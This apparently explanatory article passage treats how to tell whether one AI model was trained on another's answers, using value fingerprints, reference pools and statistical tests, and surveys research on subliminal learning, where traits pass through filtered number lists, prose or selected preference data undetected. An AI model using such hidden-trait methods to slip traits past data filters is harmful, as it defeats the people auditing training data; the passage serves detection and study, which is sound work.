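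They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every base model, posts about a foundation lay further along that foundation's direction than posts about social conventions did. Some of the differences were small, but all 35 combinations of model and foundation passed the test. Models from several companies had therefore learned to distinguish the same moral concepts before anyone trained them to be assistants.

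A model can recognise a concept without giving it priority. It may distinguish loyalty clearly from fairness and still rank loyalty last. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, fine-tuning the same base model on different data produced very different stances on immigration, which suggests that post-training strongly influences the values an assistant expresses. Pretraining probably gives models similar moral concepts and common associations, while post-training changes how strongly they favour each value.

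### Real differences between models

Post-training affected the models differently. Yu and colleagues found that it made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral, but made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. It also changed how easily the researchers could influence the models' answers to a moral questionnaire by strengthening one of the directions. The Qwen assistants were two to four times harder to influence than their base models, while the smaller Llama assistant and the Mistral assistant were easier.

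Behaviour can differ too. Claude's and Grok's rankings of 3,302 values were negatively correlated. This is compatible with the near-perfect agreement on dilemmas because the lists of values are so different. Almost any assistant would rank saving lives above receiving a parrot, and a list with many such easy comparisons will produce high correlations. The 3,302 values all came from Claude's conversations, so an assistant might reasonably favour most of them, which leaves more room for models to differ.

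Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant preference for achievement over security in DeepSeek, but not in GPT-4o or Gemini. Their tests compared values within each model, so they can't establish that DeepSeek differed from the other two. Two models with nearly the same preference can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

### Subtracting what the models share

If nearly all assistants rank honesty above tradition, the correlation between two profiles will mostly reflect that common ranking. To remove it, the investigator measures a reference pool, a set of models believed to be unrelated to the suspected pair, and subtracts the pool's average score for each value. What remains of a model's profile is its value fingerprint, the part that sets it apart from unrelated models. The correlation between two fingerprints measures their excess similarity:

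excess similarity of A and B = correlation(A − pool average, B − pool average)

Suppose the investigator scores A, B and two more assistants, C and D, on four values from 0 to 10:

| | Honesty | Fairness | Freedom | Tradition | Value fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool average | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | |
| A | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
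| C | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 | −0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 |
| D | 8.8 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.3, −0.3 |

All four assistants rank the values in the same order, so every pair looks closely matched at first. Subtracting the pool's average changes the results completely:

| Pair | Correlation between profiles | Correlation between fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.93 | −1 |
| A and B | 0.98 | 0 |
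| A and D | 1.00 | +1 |

B and C differ from the average in exactly opposite ways. A and B agree about honesty and freedom but differ in opposite directions on fairness and tradition, so their agreements and differences cancel out. Only A and D share a fingerprint, and D's is 60% as strong as A's. D might have learned from A and picked up only part of its values, but both could also have learned from the same data.

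Fingerprints are more sensitive to measurement error than whole profiles are. If the margin of error on each score were 0.5, every fingerprint in the table could be noise, even though the order of the four values would still be clear. The investigator should calculate a margin of error for the excess similarity itself, for example by resampling the questions.

The profiles must also have the same scale. A decisive model's scores are further apart than a hesitant model's, so two decisive models will both be above average on popular values and below average on unpopular ones. Their fingerprints would match even if each ranked the values exactly as the pool does. Rescaling every profile to the same spread before subtracting prevents this. A and D exaggerate the pool's ranking, but rescaling still leaves their correlation at almost +1. Comparisons of models' weights, writing or mistakes need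 similar corrections for what unrelated models share.

### Choosing the reference pool

An unsuitable pool can make two fingerprints match when they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the investigator uses a pool of older, weaker models with an average of (7, 6, 5, 3). B's fingerprint becomes (+2, 0, −1, −1) and C's becomes (+1, +1, 0, −2). Their correlation rises from −1 to +0.67 because both now differ from the pool in ways most modern assistants do. The pool should therefore contain models similar in capability and age to the ones being compared.

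A small pool also makes unrelated models look more alike, even if its members are well chosen. The investigator subtracts the pool's average from both profiles, so any quirk in that average appears in both fingerprints. If all the models vary independently and to the same extent, a pool of n models gives two unrelated models an excess similarity of about 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 for four models and 0.05 for 19.

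The pool can also hide a real match if it contains relatives of the suspected teacher. If half of its members were students of A with A's exact profile, its average would be (8.75, 6.75, 4.25, 1.25). D's score would then differ from the average by only 0.05 on each value, which no realistic test could detect. This is a practical problem because many model families have OpenAI's models somewhere in their ancestry. Including A and D themselves in the pool has a similar effect. If the pool contained only A and D, their fingerprints would be exact opposites.

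Since no pool is certain to be free of relatives, the investigator should repeat the calculation with several pools, leaving out one company's models at a time. A match that depends on whether one company's models are included is weak evidence. The investigator should also estimate how much excess similarity unrelated models have by chance, for example by treating each pair in the pool as the suspected pair, subtracting the average of the other members, and recording the correlation. If A and B's correlation is no higher than many of these, it gives little reason to suspect distillation.

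### Searching through many pairs

Some unrelated fingerprints will match by luck, especially when the list of values is short. With four values and random, bell-shaped differences from the average, 5% of unrelated pairs will have a correlation above 0.9. Comparing ten unrelated models gives 45 pairs and about two such matches on average. Comparing 100 gives 4,950 pairs and about 250 false matches. If an investigator reports only the most similar pair, a chance match would look like evidence that one model was trained on the other.

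The 47 human participants in *Knowing But Not Doing* form 1,081 pairs. Even if their profiles were pure noise, three or four pairs would be expected to have a correlation of −0.79 or lower, so that figure alone is weak evidence of how much people's values conflict.

Agreement on a few values also poorly predicts agreement on the rest. *Randomness, Not Representation* grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions, then tried to reproduce the groups using fewer dimensions. With only a few, the new groups matched the originals at close to chance level, both for real survey data and for models answering on behalf of each country.

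The best protection is to name the suspected pair, the values and the pool before measuring. If the suspicion came from a search, the investigator should test the pair again with new questions or set a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false match among 45 pairs below 5%, the threshold must be one that each unrelated pair would pass only about 0.1% of the time. With four values, that means a correlation above 0.998, which is too demanding for noisy scores. A search through many models therefore requires a much longer list of values.

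## Whether distillation passes on a teacher's values

A value fingerprint can reveal distillation only if student models inherit it from their teacher. They probably do when the teacher's answers contain opinions. For example, after Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations with GPT-3.5, the models took more neutral positions on immigration. But a developer who wants the skills of a rival's model may ask it only for solutions to mathematics, programming or reasoning problems. Training on such answers is called task-only distillation. It is less obvious that this could pass on values, because the answers contain no explicit opinions.

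### Teachers with opposite opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this by giving teachers opposite opinions and checking whether their students differed in the same way. They used OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American surveys that records how different groups answered. For each of three attributes (party, education and religion), they compared two groups and kept only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. This left 200 questions on party, 156 on education and 104 on religion. They scored each model by how often it sided with the first group:

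agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often.

The team trained the teachers, all copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, on paraphrased survey questions with a chosen mixture of the two groups' answers. Training exaggerated the mixture. A teacher fine-tuned on 60% Democratic and 40% Republican answers sided with the Democrats 72% of the time. Some teachers had only supervised fine-tuning, while others then received DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method), or both. For each attribute and training method, the team chose two teachers that leaned opposite ways. On party, the Democratic-leaning teachers scored between 0.70 and 0.77 and the Republican-leaning ones between 0.22 and 0.26.

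Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests. WinoGrande asks which of two options completes a sentence, MMLU covers general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The team fine-tuned three small base models on each set of answers: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B. Finally, they gave these students the survey questions and compared the students of opposing teachers:

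preference gap = agreement of the group 1 teacher's student − agreement of the group 2 teacher's student

Both students start from the same base model, so the subtraction removes any opinions that came from it. A positive gap means the students differ in the same direction as their teachers.

The average gap was positive for every attribute, every way of training the teacher, every source of questions and every student. It was also positive on survey questions that the teachers had not trained on. But the students' gaps were far smaller than the teachers', as these averages in percentage points show:

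| Models | Questions the teachers trained on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The students reproduced 2% to 9% of their teachers' difference on the first set of questions and 3% to 13% on the second. The largest gaps were on religion. Teachers trained with fine-tuning and then GRPO passed on the most, and those trained with fine-tuning and then DPO passed on the least, even though the team had chosen teachers with similar agreement scores. How strongly a teacher expresses a value is therefore a poor predictor of how much of it a student will inherit.

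Part of the gap may come from a habit of choosing certain option numbers. On 67% of the religion questions that the teachers trained on, the first group's usual answer had a higher number than the second group's. The teachers carried this pattern over to WinoGrande, which also has numbered options. There, two opposing religion teachers trained with GRPO differed by 65 percentage points in how often they chose option 1. A student that copied this habit would seem to share its teacher's religious opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the survey options for models trained like the teachers, the models' leanings usually reversed too.

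Liu and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because MMLU and GSM8K also produced positive gaps. The teachers chose MMLU's lettered options about equally often, and GSM8K requires written solutions, so this is a good argument that some transfer is real. But the largest gaps came from religion and from teachers trained with GRPO, and the habit was strongest where religion and GRPO were combined, so the averages may overstate how much opinion passed to the students. Retesting the students with the options reversed would measure any overstatement.

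The experiment also differs from commercial distillation in ways that could change the result. The teachers' opinions were deliberately strong, which makes transfer easier to detect. But the teachers were not very capable. They solved 41% of the GSM8K problems on average, while the Qwen student solved 69% before learning from them and 30% afterwards. A developer would choose a better teacher and probably collect more than 5,000 answers.

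### A liking for cats in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a model in its system prompt that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

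A student model trained on number sequences from a teacher that favors cats often names cats as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found such effects reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B they found them only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Training on a teacher's computer code or written reasoning can also pass on a trait.

An experiment with a small image-recognition network helps explain this. The network has one output for each of the ten digits, plus three spare outputs. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, which also changed its spare outputs because they depend on the same internal weights. They then trained a student that started with the teacher's original weights, only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits even though its training included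 no images of them.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. As Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss, which is the error that the teacher's training reduced.

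The reasoning is short if the student minimises squared error. Let d be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be a matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs for a given input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one step of size η towards those outputs changes its weights by

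student's change = η JᵀJd

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · (η JᵀJd) = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap between the student's step and d can't be negative, whatever the input was. If d was a small step that reduced the teacher's loss, the student's step will also reduce that loss or leave it unchanged. Imitating a teacher's numbers can therefore move a student towards everything else the teacher learned.

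A student with different starting weights has a different J, and d no longer describes a meaningful change to its weights, so the guarantee no longer holds, though transfer may still occur. The proof also doesn't give the size of the effect, and it applies only to small steps and to teachers whose weights have changed. A system prompt changes no weights, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiments that used a prompt to make the teacher love cats.

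### What the student learns

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of subliminal learning from prompted teachers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way. The team recorded a model's activity with and without the prompt about loving cats, and averaged the difference to get a teacher vector. They got a student vector by comparing the trained student with the original model.

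The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the teacher vector to a model with no cat prompt was enough to make its number lists pass on the trait. Removing it from a prompted teacher eliminated nearly all the effect. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed over half the behaviour it had acquired.

On this account, the vector for loving cats also happens to affect which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same weights can predict those numbers better by adopting the vector, which also makes it like cats. In another model, the vector for cats affects numbers differently, so adopting it doesn't help that model predict the teacher's numbers. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's vectors made Qwen's number lists harder to predict.

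The account also predicts that a trait won't transfer if its vector has no effect on a model's stated preferences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no such effect, and students didn't acquire these preferences. However, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) later changed the training settings and strongly transferred the preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model. A failed transfer may therefore be due more to how the student was trained than to the trait.

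Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of the explanation. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which supports the idea that accidental connections in the shared weights carry the trait. But the steering-vector account held only for teachers they had biased with a vector. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without any internal change resembling the animal's vector.

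The two teams defined the vector differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the prompt that had biased the teacher. Both accounts imply that subliminal learning should be strongest when teacher and student have nearly the same weights.

### Transfer between different models

Later experiments found transfer between models with different weights, but it was usually much weaker. Feng and colleagues told a Qwen model to love cats, asked it for a million number lists, and then trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the lists with the same settings. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama model had not named cats once in 1,000 answers, so the training did have a small effect on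 it.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the ways in which two models can differ. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, for which they could vary the random starting weights, the order of the pretraining data and the architecture independently. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from teachers without the trait. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control:

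| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these counts were far above chance, so transfer requires neither shared starting weights nor a shared architecture. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary text. Swapping teacher and student could also greatly change how much transferred.

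Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. These probabilities reveal more than text does, because the teacher can raise the probability of "bear" without writing the word. In a version of this training that used only the teacher's most probable words, transfer fell sharply when the team excluded animal names. A developer who has only a competitor's finished answers can't use this method.

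Ordinary prose carries traits between model families more easily than numbers do. In the phantom transfer experiment, researchers tell a teacher to love something, such as Catholicism, and have it answer everyday instructions. They remove every answer that seems to reveal the preference, yet students from other families still acquire it. Feng and colleagues found that the filter had missed some clues, such as the words "grace" or "reverence", which appeared in about one answer in 200. When they generated new answers and filtered them more strictly, students named Catholicism about half as often in one training set-up.

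Some of this transfer is therefore ordinary learning from faint hints. That matters for the theory of subliminal learning, but less for an investigator. A developer who distils a competitor's assistant has little reason to remove such hints, so commercial distillation could pass on more of a teacher's values than experiments with filtered data suggest.

A student model can even pick up a trait that suggests the wrong teacher. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, then trained a Gemma student on number lists the teacher wrote. After 100,000 examples, the student ranked GPT as its own most likely identity.

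Preference datasets can carry hidden traits too. Logit-linear selection uses a model with a biasing prompt, such as one about loving owls, to filter an existing dataset, keeping the pairs in which the prompt most increases the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that traits hidden this way transfer to different student models. The biased model only selects the pairs, so two assistants trained on the selection could share a trait without either learning from the other's answers.

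### More data and related traits

Whether a student picks up a trait can depend on how it is trained. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights instead, and concluded that LoRA caused the effect.

Feng and colleagues showed that the amount of data also matters. With 25,800 number lists, a student trained with the lowest rank named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, both methods transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was much less effective than adding new lists. Companies that distil on a large scale may therefore pass on traits that a small pilot study would miss.

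More data also makes the inherited trait more precise. Dong and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and checked whether the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal increased more than its preference for any other. This happened for two of the animals when the student was trained on 1,000 examples, and for 14 when it was trained on 40,000. With smaller datasets, a teacher's preference for tigers could show up in the student as a preference for lions, and several plant preferences showed up as a preference for ferns or roses.

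Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, mapped these side effects for sets of 30 traits, including colours, cities and animals. For each teacher, they measured the average change in the student's log probability of every trait in the set after training. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's liking for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests (75%), another trait gained more than the teacher's own. If the traits had gained at random, this would have happened in about 870. Training therefore favours the teacher's own trait, but not very precisely, and related traits tend to gain together.

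All of Zhao and Zhong's student models had the same starting weights as their teachers, so transfer between different companies' models may be even less accurate. An investigator who checks only A's most unusual value could miss an inherited trait that appears in a neighbouring value. Comparing whole fingerprints would catch more of these shifts. But if a rare preference becomes a popular one, such as emerald becoming green, the student's profile may look no different from an unrelated model's.

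### Later generations and further training

Traits can survive several rounds of distillation. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B model to express a love of owls, trained a fresh copy of Qwen on number lists the first model generated, and then used that student as the next teacher, continuing for ten generations. The first teacher mentioned owls in all of its answers to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original Qwen model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

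These figures average three chains, and the researchers chose two of the three teachers because a large share of their replies passed the filter. In a separate chain, the teacher replied mostly in words, which left little training data, and the trait disappeared. Every generation started from the same Qwen weights, which is the most favourable condition for subliminal learning. The slow decline is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a chain that passes through several companies.

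An inherited trait can also go unnoticed if the model is tested with the wrong prompt. The tenth-generation students never mentioned owls when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, although their internal activity still showed the change. Nief and colleagues also found that one set of students named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% without it. An investigator should therefore test B both with its developer's usual system prompt and without one, and do the same for the reference pool.

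Most assistants go through more training after distillation, which may erase the values they inherited. Liu and colleagues took 11 models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from almost none to almost complete, and trained them further on survey answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning made all of them neutral when the new data was roughly balanced. DPO on balanced data left them close to their earlier positions. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the 11 never became neutral, whatever the mixture of answers.

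Two models with the same agreement score can still differ because of their earlier training. Liu and colleagues instructed neutral models to ignore the question and give the opposing group's answer. Among models with three stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage complied on 38% of questions, while those that had once leaned clearly to one side complied on only 1% to 4%. Testing how easily their answers change might distinguish between these models, though a value profile would not.

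### Inherited values in released models

Distillation is most likely to pass on the values that the teacher's answers express openly. If B's developer collected A's replies to everyday requests, B would have many examples of A's refusals, cautious wording and opinions to imitate. Values that few of the answers touch on are less likely to carry over, especially if the developer's own fine-tuning covers the same topics. For instance, a version of Qwen tuned on Claude's answers kept Qwen's positions on China. A teacher's writing style appears in nearly every answer, so it may leave a clearer trace than the teacher's values.

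Strong subliminal transfer is unlikely between competitors. It works best when teacher and student start from the same weights, and a company that has only a competitor's answers can't start from the competitor's weights. A strong hidden trait in B would therefore suggest that the two models share weights as well as data.

The transfer that Liu and colleagues measured would be very hard to recognise in a single released model. Suppose that A sides with one group 10 points more often than the average unrelated model does, and that B inherits 9% of this difference, or 0.9 points. Suppose too that the scores of unrelated models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a shift of δ and a standard deviation of σ, the typical likelihood ratio in favour of distillation is

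e^(δ²/2σ²)

This gives a ratio of 1.004 for one value. Reaching a ratio of 30 would take about 840 independent values of this kind. If A's answers expressed its opinions openly and B inherited 80% of each difference, 11 independent values would be enough. The content of the training data therefore matters far more than whether task-only transfer is possible in principle.

Researchers can detect small shifts because they choose the teacher's trait and train a matching student without it. Liu and colleagues also averaged results over 45 pairs of students for each base model, which helped because retraining a teacher with a different random seed typically moved its agreement score by 2 to 6 points, about as much as the gaps they were measuring. Someone investigating whether B was trained on A has only one B and no version of it trained without A's answers. Having that version to compare against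 matters because Dong and colleagues found that even number lists from an ordinary Qwen model, with no added trait, changed a Gemma student's behaviour.

An investigator can make up for some of this by training two new students from the same open base model with the same questions, one learning from A and the other from an unrelated assistant. The investigator would then compare A and B on the values that moved towards A only in the first student. Repeating the experiment with several base models and kinds of questions would also show how often a student of A acquires those values, which the investigator needs to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

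## Separating distillation from shared data

If A and B remain unusually alike after the investigator subtracts what unrelated models share, and the match holds with new questions and different reference pools, B may have been trained on A's answers. But both developers may have used the same dataset, or started from base models that already had similar values. These causes act at different stages of training, so the investigator needs to know how each stage affects a model's values.

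### What the base model contributes

A reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, is usually an existing language model that a developer has trained further on a preference dataset. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that two reward models trained on the same preference dataset can favour different values, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the scores.

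Their method is called exhaustive token search. A token is a word or part of a word, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The researchers took ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead. They then checked where two sets of words from psychology ranked by score. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love", concern relationships.

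The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models scored answers naming the worst thing ever. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers of a Gemma-based reward model included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based one. Earlier work by some of the same researchers examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

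The difference was already there in the pretrained models. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues gave each possible answer a score:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the answer and q is the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor stops answers that neither model would give from dominating the comparison. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants.

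The team also trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants with identical data and settings. On a dataset of 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two models shrank for about the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With another dataset, about 100,000 preferences removed most of the gap, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after the same number. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 preferences, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

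A shared preference dataset is therefore a weaker explanation for a match than it first appears, at least if A and B have unrelated base models. A shared reward model could be a stronger one, because it also carries the leanings of the model it was built on. For example, Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was trained with a reward model that Nvidia had built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Nemotron could have picked up some of Qwen's leanings this way without copying its weights. It is uncertain how much of a reward model's bias reaches the assistant, because Christian and colleagues measured how reward models scored very short answers but did not train assistants with those models.

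### What shared datasets contribute

Fine-tuning on the same examples can make models from different companies more alike. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive. Llama and Qwen models both moved towards the most common stance in whichever of the two datasets they were trained on, even though neither dataset's creators had set out to teach opinions.

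Liu and colleagues found the same with human opinions. When Qwen and OLMo base models were trained on the same survey answers as the Llama teachers, they also exaggerated the majority's views and carried some of them over to questions the data didn't cover. The sequence of training methods affected this exaggeration more than the choice of base model did.

Differences in training data may explain why these results seem to conflict with the persistent gap between Llama and Gemma reward models. Liu and colleagues trained models directly on opinions, whereas ordinary preference datasets consist mostly of general requests. Models plausibly converge on the values their shared data addresses and keep their base model's leanings on the rest.

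Models trained on the same preference data can end up with different values if their developers use different algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled the supportive answers as better. Training on these pairs raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 percentage points with DPO and by 15 with a simpler method called SimPO. PPO, the reinforcement-learning method they tested, had no effect, probably because it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

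An investigator who could predict how a dataset changes a model's values could check whether a public dataset accounts for the match between A and B. Researchers tried this with several open models, including a small version of Olmo 3, using the same collection of value conflicts as the LessWrong rankings. They estimated how strongly the training examples favoured each value, either from the text or from the model's internal activity, and then compared the predicted changes with the real ones.

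The predictions were generally better than chance, but the researchers considered the results somewhat inconclusive. Much of the success came from values that often lead a model to refuse requests, which rose and fell together. Several hundred matching values could therefore reflect little more than A and B refusing about equally often. Two models can also become alike without sharing data. The researchers trained copies of a Llama model on separate datasets about finance, medicine and sport, each designed to cause misbehaviour, and the copies ended up with similar value rankings.

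Preference optimisation also changed Olmo's values considerably. Supervised fine-tuning had made the model more cautious, and DPO then made it less so. This differs from Bhatia and colleagues' finding that standard preference data changed values only slightly, so an investigator shouldn't rule out a shared preference dataset based on that finding alone.

### Datasets with a hidden teacher

UltraFeedback is among the most widely used public preference datasets. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), its creators collected instructions from several older datasets, had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one, and had GPT-4 rate all 255,864 answers for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, was trained on UltraFeedback, according to *Aligning Large Language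 Models with Human Feedback* (2026). *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another large dataset, Nectar, in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt.

When two developers train on UltraFeedback, both teach their models GPT-4's judgements. The models share training data, but each is also indirectly distilled from GPT-4. If A is the model that made the judgements in a shared dataset, B has learned from A even though B's developer never sent A a prompt.

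*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides some evidence on how much of a teacher model's values can pass to a student through scores. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B as teachers, one to accept harm to people when a business goal conflicts with human safety and the other to avoid it. Student models then wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions, and a teacher only scored those answers. In later tests on workplace scenarios, a student based on IBM's Granite avoided harming people 33.4% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher's scores, and 42.5% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher's. For a Qwen2.5 student, the figures were 28.4% and 35.8%.

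A judge can therefore influence a student without writing any of the training text. But these teachers gave far more detailed feedback than a preference dataset does, because training compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for the answers. UltraFeedback reduces GPT-4's judgment to a few ratings per answer. Bhatia and colleagues also found that the dataset's higher-rated and lower-rated answers differ mostly in style, so GPT-4's stylistic preferences may pass to a student more readily than its political or moral views.

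Datasets for supervised fine-tuning can contain a model's full answers. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) lists the popular datasets Alpaca and SlimOrca as collections of output from OpenAI's GPT models. Newer datasets draw on other models. The documentation for *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, lists among its public datasets one with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and critiques by Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another from a Qwen3 model, and a third from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

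Creators of new datasets then reuse the old ones. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open post-training datasets rework existing ones or distil stronger models. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), which traces the origins of 83 popular datasets, notes that some descriptions say only that a dataset is "based on" another. Rewriting the text doesn't necessarily remove the original teacher's influence. When Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the teachers' answers, the students still differed depending on the original teacher, and some also picked up tendencies from the rewriter.

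A few model families dominate this supply. Adhikesaven and colleagues counted the models and datasets that depended directly on each family for training, and found 167 for Qwen, 157 for Llama, 81 for DeepSeek and 65 for GPT-4. These figures cover only what developers disclosed, but they show that two companies could easily have the same hidden teacher without either knowing it.

### What each explanation predicts

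The explanations for a match lead to different predictions about when it arose and which models it involves. This table omits shared weights, which can be tested more directly by comparing the models' parameters. An asterisk marks a prediction with at least partial experimental support. The other predictions come from reasoning, and no study described here has tested them.

| Explanation | Already in the base models? | Appears at one release? | Points to one teacher? | Extends beyond the dataset's topics? | Which came first? |
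|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B learned from A's answers | No, unless A's text entered B's pretraining | Yes, a release of B | Yes, A* | Yes, for some traits* | A |
| A third model taught both | No, with the same exception | Yes, one release of each | Yes, the third model* | Yes, for some traits* | The third model |
| Both used the same dataset or reward model | No | Yes, one release of each | Only if one model wrote or judged the data | Yes, at least to similar questions* | The dataset; A or B may be older |
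| Their pretraining text was similar | Yes* | No | No | Yes, because no single dataset is responsible | Either |
| Their developers chose the same norms | No | Only if a developer changed its norms | No | Only where the norms apply | Either |

The investigator can check B's base model only if its developer has published it. Base models answer questionnaires badly, but the investigator can compare the probabilities they give to particular words, as Christian and colleagues did. If B's base model is not close to A, similar pretraining is a poor explanation for the match. If it is already as close to A as the finished assistant is, post-training didn't create the match. This second result is harder to interpret, because B's pretraining data may have included web text written by A.

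Comparing successive releases of B can narrow down when its similarity to A arose. If B's first two versions had no excess similarity to A and the third had a lot, something changed between the second and third, but a new public dataset could explain the jump as well as distillation could. Comparing B with several versions of A would help distinguish these explanations. If B learned from A's answers, it should most resemble a version of A that was available while B was in training. A closer match with a version released later would suggest that both developers had adopted something new, such as the same dataset.

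Release dates can rule out that model B was trained on model A's answers, because B can't have learned from answers that didn't exist yet. They can't confirm it, because almost every new assistant was released after some model it could have learned from. The comparison should use the date B's training ended, which may be months before its release.

A shared dataset may cause two models to agree even on topics it doesn't cover. In the experiments with survey answers, models trained on some political questions also changed their answers to others. The investigator should therefore choose traits that are far from anything in the dataset and that no developer would deliberately teach, such as a preference for certain metaphors. Agreement on these traits would be evidence against both the shared dataset and the independent choice of norms as explanations. Agreement only on values that both companies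 have published as rules would suggest that they chose the same norms independently.

### Testing for a third teacher

The investigator can test for a hidden teacher by adding a suspected one, C, to the comparison. Suppose that C taught both A and B, and that everything else that makes A and B distinctive is unrelated. Their excess similarity should then be

r(A,B) = r(A,C) × r(B,C)

If A's fingerprint correlates with C's at 0.6 and B's correlates with C's at 0.4, C alone would produce a correlation of only 0.24 between A and B. An actual correlation of 0.7 would mean that A and B share something they didn't get from C.

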